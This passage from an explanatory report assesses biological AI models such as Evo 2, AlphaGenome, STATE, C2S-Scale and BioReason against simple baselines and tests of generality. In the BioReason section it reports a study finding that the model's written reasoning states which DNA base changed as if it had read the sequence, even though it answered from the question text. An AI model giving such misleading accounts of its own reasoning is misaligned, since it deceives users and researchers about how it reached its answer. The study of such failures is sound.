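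High scores can also exaggerate how well a model predicts the effects of individual mutations. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update published with the *Nature* article, describes a test on farm animals in which Evo 2 reached an AUROC of 0.92. When the researchers compared only mutations of the same type, the score fell to 0.84. Part of the first score came from telling apart broad types of mutation, some of which are usually more harmful than others.

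### AlphaGenome and the value of laboratory measurements

AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, also reads a million bases of DNA, but it learned from laboratory measurements. It was trained to predict 5,930 sets of measurements from humans and 1,128 from mice, including how active each gene is in various tissues and where proteins attach to the DNA. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best available model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what mutations do.

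Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) compared it with the 20-billion-parameter Evo 2 in *BEND 2.0*. They treated both models the same way, leaving each network unchanged and fitting a simple formula to its internal numbers. The baseline in the last column fits a formula to counts of short DNA "words", with no neural network. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | Evo 2 | AlphaGenome | Baseline |
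|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect splicing (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| How a mutation's effect differs between two cell types (correlation) | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Picking the right tissue out of 51 from predicted gene activity | 22% | 65% | 8% |

Splicing is the step in which a cell cuts parts out of a gene's RNA copy and joins the rest. On the second task, Evo 2 did worse than the word counts, although it was among the best models at predicting a missing base, which is what it had trained to do. In another test, it identified 55 per cent of the bases in a set of regulatory sequences, but its scores for mutations there had a correlation of only 0.045 with the measured effects. These results show that a model can predict DNA sequences well and still be poor at predicting what the DNA does.

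A plausible reason for the failure on cell types is that Evo 2 was trained only on DNA sequences. Nearly all the cells in a person's body have the same DNA. Liver cells differ from blood cells mainly in which genes they use, and the training data doesn't include that information.

Bjerregaard and colleagues also tested a third model, NTv3, before and after its developers trained it on laboratory measurements. The larger version's correlation on splicing rose from 0.19 to 0.56. The architecture did not change, so the improvement came from the additional training. This suggests that Evo 2 is limited mainly by a lack of functional data, and that more DNA or more parameters might not make up for it.

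AlphaGenome is a fairly broad model, and narrower ones sometimes beat it. SpliceAI, a 2019 program that only predicts splicing, scored 0.67 on the first task in the table. Avsec and colleagues found AlphaGenome ahead in six of their own seven splicing tests, so which model does better depends on the test. In their ablations, a model trained on every kind of measurement generally outperformed versions trained on one kind, which suggests that breadth helped overall. But to predict which mutations change how open the DNA is, training on measurements of openness alone was enough.

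### What researchers found inside Evo 2

To find out what Evo 2 had learned, Brixi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on its internal activity. This second network breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features that were active mostly on known kinds of DNA.

Researchers found features inside Evo 2 that matched the start and end of coding segments, the sites where regulatory proteins attach, and two common shapes that parts of proteins fold into. The coding features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. Another feature responded to viral DNA that had become part of bacterial genomes, and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. It still responded when the researchers scrambled those pieces, so the model had apparently learned where they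 occur and not just memorised viral sequences.

These findings make it unlikely that Evo 2 only stores its training data. They are weaker evidence about how it makes predictions, because a feature can match a biological concept without having much effect on the output. The team also searched for concepts biologists already had, which can't show how much of biology Evo 2 has missed.

### Which designs worked in cells

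Evo 2 can continue a piece of DNA as a language model continues a text. Brixi and colleagues gave it parts of the human mitochondrial genome, the separate genome in the cell's energy-producing structures, and had it write 250 new versions of about 16,000 bases each. Gene-finding software identified the right numbers of genes in them. They also gave it the first 10,500 bases of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a very small genome, and it wrote about 600,000 more. Nearly 70 per cent of the genes in the result resembled known protein families, compared with 18 per cent for the earlier Evo 1. Evo 2 also generated a yeast chromosome, which had fewer genes than a real one.

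The team checked all of these by computer. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a critique from 2025, points out that nobody had built any of the generated genomes and tested them in living cells. It adds that some of the tests may measure how well Evo 2 recalls similar sequences from its training data. A bacterium may need hundreds of genes to work together, so a genome in which most genes look plausible could still be useless.

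The chromatin designs have much better support. Chromatin is DNA packed together with proteins, and a cell can use a gene more easily where the packing is open. The team wanted DNA that would be open in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 proposed pieces of 128 bases, and Enformer and Borzoi, two older models trained on laboratory data, predicted how open each piece would be. The program kept the best pieces and had Evo 2 continue from them. The team wrote "EVO2" in Morse code by arranging short and long open regions.

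The preprint evaluated the results only with Enformer and Borzoi. Arc Institute reports that collaborators at the University of Washington have since made the DNA and put it into mouse stem cells, where the measured pattern agreed closely with the predicted one (AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95). Designing DNA to be more open in one human cell line than in another was harder, and only 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference.

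Evo 2 could not have done this alone, because it has no information about how open DNA is. But when the team replaced its proposals with random bases, the same amount of searching gave worse designs, and Enformer's and Borzoi's predictions for them agreed less. As in AlphaEvolve, a model proposes candidates and a program scores them, but no part of this system is a general language model.

Researchers have also tested whole genomes in the laboratory, though very small ones. After further training on related viruses that infect bacteria, Evo models designed genomes with about 11 genes, and 16 of the 285 tested could reproduce.

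### Can Evo 2 learn a new task from examples?

A language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, is one reason people regard such models as general. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Evo 2 has it too.

They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight 0s and 1s into another, such as flipping every digit, which changes 01011100 to 10100011. For Evo 2, they replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen bases. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, the example becomes ACACCCAA followed by CACAAACC. Each task gave the model some examples of a rule and a new string to apply it to. They gave the same tasks to Qwen3, a family of general language models, with random digits in place of the bases.

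Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples. After 128 examples, the two larger Evo 2 models got more than 40 per cent of the answers right. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest that Breslow and colleagues tested, got nearly 35 per cent. Training Evo 2 and Qwen3 took broadly similar amounts of computing, which some laws use to decide which models to regulate.

The result doesn't show that Evo 2 learns better than a language model. Breslow and colleagues describe it as proof only that the ability exists, and acknowledge that their format may have favoured Evo 2. Qwen3 had little experience of long strings of two repeated digits, and improved greatly when the researchers used 0s and 1s instead. Evo 2 also learned slowly. After one example it did worse than a program that always guesses the most common answer so far, and 128 examples is half of all possible strings. A person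 would probably spot "reverse every digit" after two or three. Still, Evo 2 wasn't trained on such puzzles, and AlphaFold 2 has no comparable ability.

### Evo 2 under the five tests

| Test | Evo 2 | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Many questions in genetics, in all domains of life | Thousands of measurements, but only for human and mouse DNA |
| Learning efficiency | No training for some new tasks, thousands of labelled examples for others, and vast pretraining | New laboratory data for each new kind of measurement |
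| All computable environments | Probably low, though it can learn some simple rules unrelated to DNA | Almost certainly very low |
| Purpose and user requests | Score or continue a DNA sequence | Predict measurements from a DNA sequence |
| Human adjustment | None to score DNA from a new species, but often a new classifier or an added predictor | None for the measurements it covers |

The first two rows are the main evidence for calling Evo 2 general. When Arc Institute launched it, Anthony Costa of NVIDIA said it "generalizes across more known biology than any other model to date". Nobody trained it to recognise harmful mutations, essential bacterial genes or unstable RNA, but its probabilities carry some information about all three. A specialist model may be more accurate on one of these tasks but useless for the others.

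However, users can only ask Evo 2 questions that can be written as DNA. It can't read a patient's symptoms, explain its scores or suggest an experiment unless developers connect it to a language model, as some have done with other DNA models. Its tasks also share a structure, so Evo 2 seems to belong with AlphaProof at G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, although it covers more of its field than most systems at that level.

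Evo 2 is general for a genome model, but it is narrow for an AI system because of how little DNA covers, not because it reads only one kind of data. The first large language models read only text, but people used them for an enormous range of tasks because people write about almost everything. DNA carries information about proteins, RNA and evolution, but very little about which cell the DNA is in, what the organism has eaten or what a doctor should do next.

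Evo 2 is therefore better evidence for the sufficiency argument than AlphaProof or AlphaEvolve, because its developers did not need a general model first. The evidence is weaker on whether its benefits are great, since so far they are mostly research tools and small laboratory successes, and a more specialised model does better on several medically important tasks.

Evo 2 gives the extrapolation argument little direct support. At most, it could show that broader training helps within one field, and even there the results are mixed. Evo 1 trained only on DNA from bacteria, archaea and their viruses. Adding DNA from plants, animals and fungi allowed Evo 2 to work on many more species, but it was no better than Evo 1 at predicting which genes bacteria and their viruses need to survive.

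## Do virtual cell models generalise within biology?

Unlike Evo 2, virtual cell models start from how active each gene is in a particular cell. A model that could predict how any human cell responds to a gene edit or a drug would be much broader than AlphaFold 2 while staying within biology. But researchers disagree about whether existing models predict these responses better than simple arithmetic does.

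### Gene activity before and after a change

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for each gene in thousands of separate cells, recording each cell as a list of up to about 20,000 numbers. Some data sets describe unaltered cells, while others come from experiments in which biologists switched a gene off, boosted it or added a drug before counting. Biologists call these changes perturbations. Arc Institute argues that models need perturbation data because unaltered cells show which genes are active together but not which gene affects which.

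Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. They have to compare treated cells with untreated ones, and the natural differences between cells can be larger than the perturbation's effect.

Laboratories can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations of genes, drugs and cell types. Arc hopes that scientists will one day run millions of simulated experiments and test only the most promising in the laboratory. It points out that about 90 per cent of drugs fail in clinical trials because they don't work well enough or cause side effects.

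Several other groups build models for this or related purposes. Biohub's *GEN highlights CZI’s virtual cell efforts as industry competitions emerge* mentions two from the Chan Zuckerberg organisation, scGenePT for perturbations and TranscriptFormer for predictions across species. The company GenBio AI has a family called AIDO, and academic groups have published scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. Many of these are single-cell foundation models, which learned general patterns of gene activity from tens of millions of cells. The review *Virtual cells* cautions that such a model is not automatically a virtual cell. A model used only to label cell types, for example, represents cells but does not predict how they change.

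### How STATE predicts a response

Arc released its first virtual cell model, STATE, in June 2025. Adduri, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State*, describe a main network that learned from more than 100 million perturbed cells. It works as follows:

1. The software groups cells by type, experimental batch and perturbation. It then pairs sets of treated cells with sets of similar untreated ones. On the largest data set, sets of 256 cells worked best.
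2. The network receives a set of untreated cells and the name of a perturbation. It uses attention to compare the cells in the set with each other, so it can allow for differences among them, such as some being about to divide.
3. It predicts the gene activity of each cell after the perturbation.
4. During training, an error measure compares the predicted set with a real set of treated cells. It compares the sets as wholes, because no predicted cell has a real counterpart.

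An optional second network, trained on 167 million cells, first compresses each cell's gene activity into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. This is meant to keep the biological differences between cells and reduce those caused by laboratories' different equipment and methods. The main network then predicts a new embedding, and a decoder turns it back into gene activity. STATE did worse when the team removed attention or trained it on one cell at a time.

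STATE's main test was to predict familiar perturbations in less familiar cells. One data set, Tahoe-100M, covers 380 drugs and 50 cancer cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing). Adduri and colleagues reserved five lines for testing, but included 30 per cent of the perturbations from each of the five in the training data. They compared STATE with other models, with the average gene activity across the perturbations already measured in the test cells, and with the average effect of the same perturbation in other cells.

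STATE did much better than these alternatives on drugs and on immune signalling proteins. On Tahoe-100M, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity was 63 per cent higher for STATE than for the best alternative. On gene edits, where the data came from only four cell lines, the margin was 5 per cent. A linear model was 20 per cent better than STATE at identifying the genes that changed most after these edits, and one of the averages was 12 per cent better at predicting the sizes of the changes. Arc claims that STATE is the first model to beat simple linear baselines consistently, which seems fair for the drug data but too strong for gene edits.

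### A baseline that adds two effects

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) appeared in *Nature Methods* two months after STATE's release and assessed earlier models much less favourably. The study tested five single-cell foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other neural networks, GEARS and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a simple component that turned their embeddings into predictions.

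The first test used leukaemia cells in which biologists had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared them with the "no change" baseline and with an additive baseline, which predicts

$$\hat{y} = y^{A} + y^{B} - y^{\varnothing}$$

Here $y^{A}$ and $y^{B}$ are a gene's measured log activities after boosting gene A alone and gene B alone, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is its log activity in untreated cells. The formula applies separately to each measured gene.

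Suppose that a third gene has an activity of 2 in untreated cells, 3 after boosting A and 4 after boosting B, on a scale where each step of 1 means a doubling. The additive baseline predicts 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 for the pair, which assumes that A's doubling and B's quadrupling combine into an eightfold increase. If the real value is 4.5, the additive baseline is wrong by 0.5 and the "no change" baseline, which predicts 2, is wrong by 2.5. The researchers calculated such errors for the 1,000 most active genes, squared them, added them up and took the square root.

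All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, even though the baseline didn't use the pairs in the training data. The baseline is hard to beat because two effects usually just add up. Of about 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, only 5,035 departed from the sum by more than chance would explain.

These exceptions are what a biologist would most want a model to find. None of the models predicted them better than a "no change" baseline, which was the comparison here because the additive baseline cannot predict any of them. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary across perturbations.

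A second test covered genes that were not perturbed in the training data. No neural network consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicts the average of the training results. The best method was a linear model that took its information about each perturbation from another perturbation data set. Pretraining on ordinary cells was only slightly better than starting from random numbers. The DNA model NTv3 showed a similar pattern.

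The study used only four data sets from two cell lines, but the researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, and other groups reached similar conclusions. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten data sets. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of the drug company Pfizer also reported that a simple method outperformed the leading neural networks.

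These results don't contradict STATE's, because the two papers tested different tasks and a model could be good at either one and bad at the other. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested how well models predict the effects of new perturbations in familiar cells, whereas Adduri and colleagues mostly tested familiar perturbations in less familiar cells.

### Which foundation models help

The most extensive reply, GenBio AI's *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, February 2026), tested more than 600 models, mostly by combining many kinds of embedding with simple prediction methods. Its main method predicts what happens when a cell loses gene X by finding the genes whose embeddings are most like X's and averaging the measured effects of losing those genes. The average should be a good guess if the embedding places genes with similar jobs close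 together.

Cole and colleagues also found no clear benefit from foundation models on the leukaemia data from the additive test. But they found large differences on a bigger data set, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. On one cell line, the best embedding closed 77 per cent of the gap between the error from predicting the average and the estimated experimental error. Experimental error is a practical limit because repeated experiments don't agree perfectly. A network that combined all the embeddings reached this limit on two of the four cell lines.

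However, the ten best embeddings all came from existing knowledge about genes. The top ones used STRING, a database of protein interactions. Others used lists of gene functions, or written descriptions of genes that a general language model had turned into numbers. Among the models trained on single cells, scGPT and AIDO.Cell beat a standard statistical summary of the data. But Geneformer ranked below the training average, and TranscriptFormer, which was trained on 112 million cells from 12 species, ranked below random embeddings.

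GenBio markets itself as a builder of foundation models, so it has an interest in concluding that they work. But its own models did not rank first, which makes the ranking easier to trust. The study's title is more favourable to virtual cells than its results are. A model of known protein interactions did best, so the results only weakly support the idea that a network can learn how cells work by training on data from enough of them. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* reports that TxPert, another model that uses a network of known biological relations, also beats additive baselines, including on cell lines absent from its training data.

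The effects of drugs were harder to predict than those of gene edits. When Cole and colleagues tested drugs that the model had not been trained on, no embedding convincingly beat the simple controls at predicting how much each gene's activity would change. Some did better at the easier task of predicting whether it would rise, fall or stay the same. This matters for drug discovery because companies often need predictions for a molecule that nobody has tried, whereas STATE's large gains on Tahoe-100M came from drugs whose effects in other cells were already in its training data.

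The team also compared their own small neural network with STATE on STATE's type of task. The small network did as well as STATE or better in three of six comparisons. Replacing its embeddings with bare labels for the perturbations made little difference, so its success was probably not due to foundation models.

### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc set up a yearly competition to give such comparisons a common test. In 2025, Arc measured the effects of turning down each of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, published part of the data and asked contestants to predict the rest. Arc Institute's *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge* explains that the institute chose stem cells because they differ greatly from the cancer cells in most public data sets, so memorising known responses would not be enough.

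More than 1,200 teams submitted results to Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. The winner, from BioMap Research, combined a single-cell foundation model with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The second-place entry was a fairly simple neural network, and the third was a statistical method that combined results from several cell lines. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all the challenge's measures.

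The organisers scored each entry on three measures:

- **Absolute error:** the average gap between the predicted and measured activity of each gene.
- **Discrimination:** whether the prediction for a perturbation is closer to that perturbation's real effect than to the effects of others.
- **Changed genes:** how many of the genes that really changed also appear in the prediction.

An entry that did worse than the average baseline on a measure got zero for it, not a negative score. Nearly all entries did worse than the baseline on absolute error, so contestants had no reason to limit that error and could concentrate on the other two measures.

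Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, shows why the discrimination score encouraged exaggerated predictions. Suppose one perturbation raises a gene's activity by 1 and another raises it by 0.1. For the first perturbation, a prediction of 1 is exactly right and is 0.9 away from the wrong answer. A prediction of 10 is 9 away from the right answer and 9.9 away from the wrong one. The difference is 0.9 in both cases, so both predictions get the same discrimination score. A cautious prediction of 0.55 is halfway between the two answers and gets no credit. According to Lapierre, the winning entry had the lowest absolute error of the top ten, but that error was still more than 37 times that of the average baseline.

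The measure of changed genes also had a problem. Lapierre split the cells from each perturbation in half and used one half to "predict" the other. Even these real measurements scored only about 39 per cent, apparently because random fluctuations in barely active genes counted as changes. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that simple transformations of random data could sometimes outscore the best models.

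Arc responded during the competition by adding a Generalist Prize based on seven measures. Altos Labs won it with a neural network pretrained on about 7 million cells, which is some evidence that deep learning can do well on a broader assessment. But simple methods also did well. Lapierre's regression came tenth in the broader ranking and first on one of its measures, the correlation between predicted and real changes. A model first described in 1970 came 15th in the main competition, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

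Lapierre's regression relied mainly on the idea that two genes that had similar effects when turned down in older experiments would probably have similar effects to each other in the stem cells. He suspects, but cannot prove, that STATE and other large models mostly learn the same thing. His method and STATE tended to succeed and fail on the same perturbations, and both did poorly when the stem cells responded differently from the cells in earlier data.

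### How the choice of test changes the ranking

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the design of a test affects its results. It compared six prediction models and three reference baselines, but did not include STATE. One experiment held back cancer cell lines at random, then held back lines chosen to be unlike those in the training data. The random test can be easier because a held-back line may have a close relative in the training data.

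For the less similar lines, the correlation between predicted and measured changes fell by only 3 per cent on average. But the overlap between the predicted and actual lists of the 50 genes that changed most fell by 21 per cent. The correlation alone would have suggested that the models generalised almost perfectly.

Methods can keep high correlations on new data and still predict poorly. In a test on immune cells from new donors, all nine methods had correlations above 0.9, yet they identified only about 35 per cent of the 50 most affected genes. On drugs with unfamiliar chemical structures, two of the methods correctly predicted the direction of about 81 per cent of significant changes, but the responses they predicted were less than a third as large as the real ones. A simple additive method got the overall size about right, but it got the direction right only 49 per cent of the time,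 no better than chance.

No method came first on all four kinds of task. In the test on cancer cell lines, PRNet was best at finding the affected genes and BioLORD at predicting overall activity. PRNet might therefore suit someone choosing a drug target, and BioLORD someone who needs a rough picture of the treated cell. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning can show advantages on measures tailored to each perturbation's specific effect that don't appear in broader averages. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the dispute over foundation models and baselines remains open.

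More data did not always help either. Mao and colleagues separately added each of two older data sets to the training data for a new study, all from the same leukaemia cell line. One addition improved the average result on all six measures, and the other made all six worse.

### Wide scope is not the same as generality

The generality of a virtual cell model depends on the range of cases it predicts better than a simple baseline does, and so far that range is much smaller than the range of inputs it accepts. A model can accept the name of almost any gene and the activity profile of almost any human cell, which gives billions of possible combinations, but so can a program that always predicts "no change". The linked foundation models that Bunne and colleagues proposed would have to beat simple baselines at every level, from molecules to tissues, before their breadth counted as generality.

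For STATE, the strongest published evidence supports these answers to the five tests:

| Test | STATE |
|---|---|
| Breadth | One kind of prediction, clearly better than averages for drugs and immune signals seen in other cells, with mixed results for gene edits |
| Learning efficiency | Some transfer to cell types with no perturbation data, after training on more than 100 million perturbed cells |
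| All computable environments | Almost certainly very low |
| Purpose and user requests | Predict gene activity after a named perturbation |
| Human adjustment | Fine-tuning for a new data set, and choices about which cells and genes to include |

The second row shows limited transfer. Adduri and colleagues pretrained STATE on Tahoe-100M, fine-tuned it on smaller data sets and tested it on a cell type in which it had seen no perturbations. It ranked perturbations by the overall strength of their effects better than the average baseline, with correlations above 0.5 on the two larger data sets. Training on drug data also helped it predict the effects of gene edits. STATE can transfer what it learns to closely related tasks, which puts it at the lower end of G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Evo 2 is at the same level but has shown a wider range of abilities.

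STATE and similar models are therefore narrow, as the sufficiency argument requires, but they have not yet brought the great benefits it also requires. They barely support the extrapolation argument. A model trained on cells from 12 species did worse than a database of protein interactions, so widening the training data was not enough to improve the predictions.

Arc Institute is now testing the ability that would matter most for a general model of the cell, which is predicting responses in entirely new contexts without perturbation data from them. *Stack* presents a 2026 model meant to do this, and *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets contestants the same task. They see only untreated cells from six cell lines and have to predict what happens when biologists turn down particular genes in them. Entries are due on 5 November 2026, and the final ranking will combine six measures.

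## What changes when language models are joined to biological models?

Evo 2 takes DNA as input and STATE takes gene activity, so a biologist can't ask either a question in ordinary words. General language models accept such questions, but they learned most of their biology from what people have written. Developers have mainly combined the two kinds of model by training a language model further on biological data, feeding a biological model's internal numbers into a language model, or letting a language model call biological tools. With all three methods, it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

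### Cells written as sentences

C2S-Scale, from Yale University and Google, is a family of language models trained to analyze cells. In *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) turn each cell's gene activity into a "cell sentence", a list of its active genes from most to least active. If a cell had 90 RNA copies of the gene MALAT1, 40 of B2M and 6 of CD3D, its sentence would be "MALAT1 B2M CD3D". The sentence omits the counts, but software can estimate them from the order of the genes because a gene's rank is closely related to its activity.

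The largest version has 27 billion parameters and started as a Gemma model, one of Google's open language models. The team trained it on more than 50 million human and mouse cells, with labels and related text such as paper abstracts. The model can identify a cell's type, predict how a cell will respond to a perturbation, or describe a data set in words. Its biological knowledge is all in one network and comes partly from the cells and partly from text about genes in Gemma's earlier training.

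Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, tested whether C2S-Scale relies on the cell data it receives. The 27-billion-parameter version identified 44.6 per cent of cell types correctly across five collections of cells. Accuracy fell to 12.7 per cent when the researchers deleted the genes that best distinguish each type, but did not change when they deleted the same number of other genes with similar activity. The model therefore relies heavily on the cell data for this task.

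No such test shows how much Gemma's general training matters. That would require a comparison with a network of the same size and design trained only on cell sentences. The larger C2S-Scale models do better than the smaller ones, but greater capacity could explain this as easily as better general knowledge.

The general training did not make C2S-Scale good at explaining its answers. When Fang and colleagues asked it for the genes behind each identification, it listed mostly genes for ribosomal proteins. Nearly all cells make these proteins, so they are of little use in telling cell types apart. Asking for an explanation also lowered its accuracy from 45 to 41 per cent.

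### The silmitasertib prediction

The best-known result from C2S-Scale concerns cancer. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, which lets the immune system recognise abnormal cells. Many tumours display too few fragments for the immune system to detect them. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for a drug that would increase this display only where a little interferon, an immune signalling protein, was already present.

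The researchers chose this question and designed the search. They gave C2S-Scale two kinds of data, from patients' tumours with some interferon activity and from isolated cancer cells with no immune surroundings. The model then predicted the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in both settings. For one candidate, silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2, it predicted a strong effect in the tumours and little or none in the isolated cells. Azizi and Perozzi say that no earlier publication had reported this effect.

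The team then tested silmitasertib on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the training data. The drug alone had no effect, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest one. Together they increased the display of protein fragments by roughly 50 per cent.

This is better evidence than a high benchmark score, because the team made the prediction before the experiment and could have been wrong. But the experiment used laboratory cells, and many drugs that work there fail in patients. Azizi and Perozzi describe the test of only one candidate, so the search's success rate is unknown. They also don't say how a simple baseline would have ranked the same drugs, and such baselines have often matched elaborate models at predicting how cells respond.

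Azizi and Perozzi report that their smaller models could not distinguish the two settings, which suggests that model size mattered. But neither they nor Fang and colleagues report testing a model without the language training, so it is unclear how much of the drug prediction came from Gemma's general knowledge and how much from the cell data.

### Feeding Evo 2's output to a language model

*BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) connects two separate models, the biological model Evo 2 and the general language model Qwen3. The researchers gave Evo 2 the normal and mutated versions of a DNA sequence, then passed the numbers it computed to Qwen3 along with a question in words. Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Evo 2 supplies knowledge of DNA sequences, Qwen3 supplies what people have written about genes and diseases, and the researchers choose the question.

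Because the parts are separate, the team could also train and test each one alone. The table gives accuracies from the first version of the paper, for the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Without Evo 2, Qwen3 received the DNA as ordinary text.

| Task | Evo 2 alone | Qwen3 alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the disease that a mutation causes | 88.3% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
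| Judge whether a single-base change in coding DNA is harmful | 70.1% | 49.0% | 80.2% |
| Judge whether an insertion, deletion or similar change is harmful | 76.2% | 61.9% | 83.9% |

The joined system did best on all three tasks, and Fallahpour and colleagues report a similar result for diseases in the published version, a rise from 86 to 98 per cent. Both parts seem to matter, though the disease test had only 290 questions, so the joined system's lead over Qwen3 alone was about 11 answers.

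The comparison with Evo 2 alone is also uneven. When testing Evo 2 alone, the researchers left it unchanged and trained only a small added network, whereas in the joined system they adjusted the language model too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training rather than from biological knowledge in Qwen3. A larger language model was also not always better. On insertions and deletions, a smaller Qwen3 joined to the same Evo 2 reached 88.2 per cent.

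### Does BioReason use the DNA?

Fang and colleagues tested a finished system, BioReason, by scrambling the DNA that Evo 2 received and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. BioReason's accuracy at naming diseases was 84.7 per cent with both the real and the scrambled DNA. Some answers changed, but the gains and losses cancelled out. They then combined the DNA from one question with the text from another, and BioReason gave the answer that fitted the text 97.9 per cent of the time.

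The wording of the questions explains much of this. One of Fallahpour and colleagues' example questions includes the name of the mutated gene, PFN1, and the fact that it acts on actin, a protein that helps cells keep their shape. A model that has learned to associate PFN1 with the nerve disease ALS can answer without using the mutation. Only 165 of the 1,449 questions had text that could fit more than one disease.

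BioReason's written reasoning can hide this, because it usually begins by stating which base changed, as if BioReason had read the DNA. Fang and colleagues tested one version whose 145 answers all gave the change as T to C, including when they scrambled the DNA. That was correct for 7 per cent of the substitutions.

Fang and colleagues tested versions of BioReason that another team had trained, because the developers had not released the original. These versions were less accurate than the original, which might use DNA more. But the pattern was much the same across 42 versions that differed in size and training settings, so a single badly trained copy is unlikely to be the cause.

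The result also applies only to naming diseases. When BioReason judges whether a mutation is harmful, it receives the gene and chromosome names, which don't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one in the same gene. Qwen3 alone did about as well as chance on single-base changes, so Evo 2 probably contributes there, though nobody seems to have repeated the scrambling test on that task.

Joined models can use their biological inputs. ChatNT, which connects a different DNA model to a language model, gets no text that could reveal the answer. When Fang and colleagues scrambled its DNA input, its accuracy at recognising one kind of splice site fell from 98.8 to 50.2 per cent. A language model seems to ignore the biological model mainly when it can get the answer more easily from the text.

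### Agents that call databases and other models

An AI agent can use a biological tool without sharing any internal numbers with it. The agent sends the tool a request, as a human user would, and reads the reply. Google's Co-Scientist is an agent system that proposes hypotheses. Google DeepMind (2026) announced its publication in *Nature* in May. Several agents built on Gemini work on a goal set by a researcher. Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* explains that a supervisor agent divides the goal into tasks. Other agents propose ideas, review them, compare them in a tournament, and refine and combine the best.

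In Co-Scientist, people still choose the overall goal, but Gemini selects the narrower questions to pursue, whereas researchers selected them for C2S-Scale and BioReason. Gemini also supplies much of the biological knowledge, and outside tools can add more. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind launches Co-Scientist multi-agent AI system for research* reports that early collaborations are exploring connections to specialised models such as AlphaFold. We cannot tell how much Gemini and its tools each contribute to Co-Scientist's hypotheses without an experiment that removes the tools or gives the same tools to a different language model.

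*BioTool* (2026) makes the second of these comparisons on a much simpler task, turning a request into a correct query to a biological database. Its test has 1,408 requests covering the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the protein database UniProt and the genome database Ensembl. Higher scores are better.

| Language model | Overall | NCBI | UniProt | Ensembl |
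|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.4 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.2 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.4 | 15.5 | 78.7 | 72.8 |

All three models could call the same databases, but GPT-5.1 did far worse with NCBI's. Access to a tool is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can use it. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

Much smaller open models did even better after fine-tuning on the *BioTool* training data. The comparison favours them, because their training requests came from the same collection as the test, while the large models were only given examples in their prompts. Even so, the part of an agent that queries databases apparently doesn't have to be a large general model. Deciding which query would help with an unsolved problem is harder, and *BioTool*'s scores don't measure it.

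### Where general and specialised models win

The BioReason table also compares a general model, Qwen3, with a specialised one, Evo 2, on the same tasks. Qwen3 was better at naming diseases, where the question included a gene's name and role, while Evo 2 was better at judging mutations, where the answer depended more on the sequence. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) finds a similar division across the field. General language models do well at flexible reasoning, summarising and finding information, but specialised models remain clearly better at predicting protein structures, modelling gene activity and aligning sequences.

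Training a general model on biological data can narrow the gap. Rizvi and colleagues found C2S-Scale competitive with scGPT and Geneformer at labelling cell types. It also beat GPT-4o and Gemini at describing groups of cells in words, but its fine-tuning gave it an advantage. GPT-4o had written the reference descriptions, and the team had fine-tuned C2S-Scale on others of the same kind, which trained it in the style that the test rewarded.

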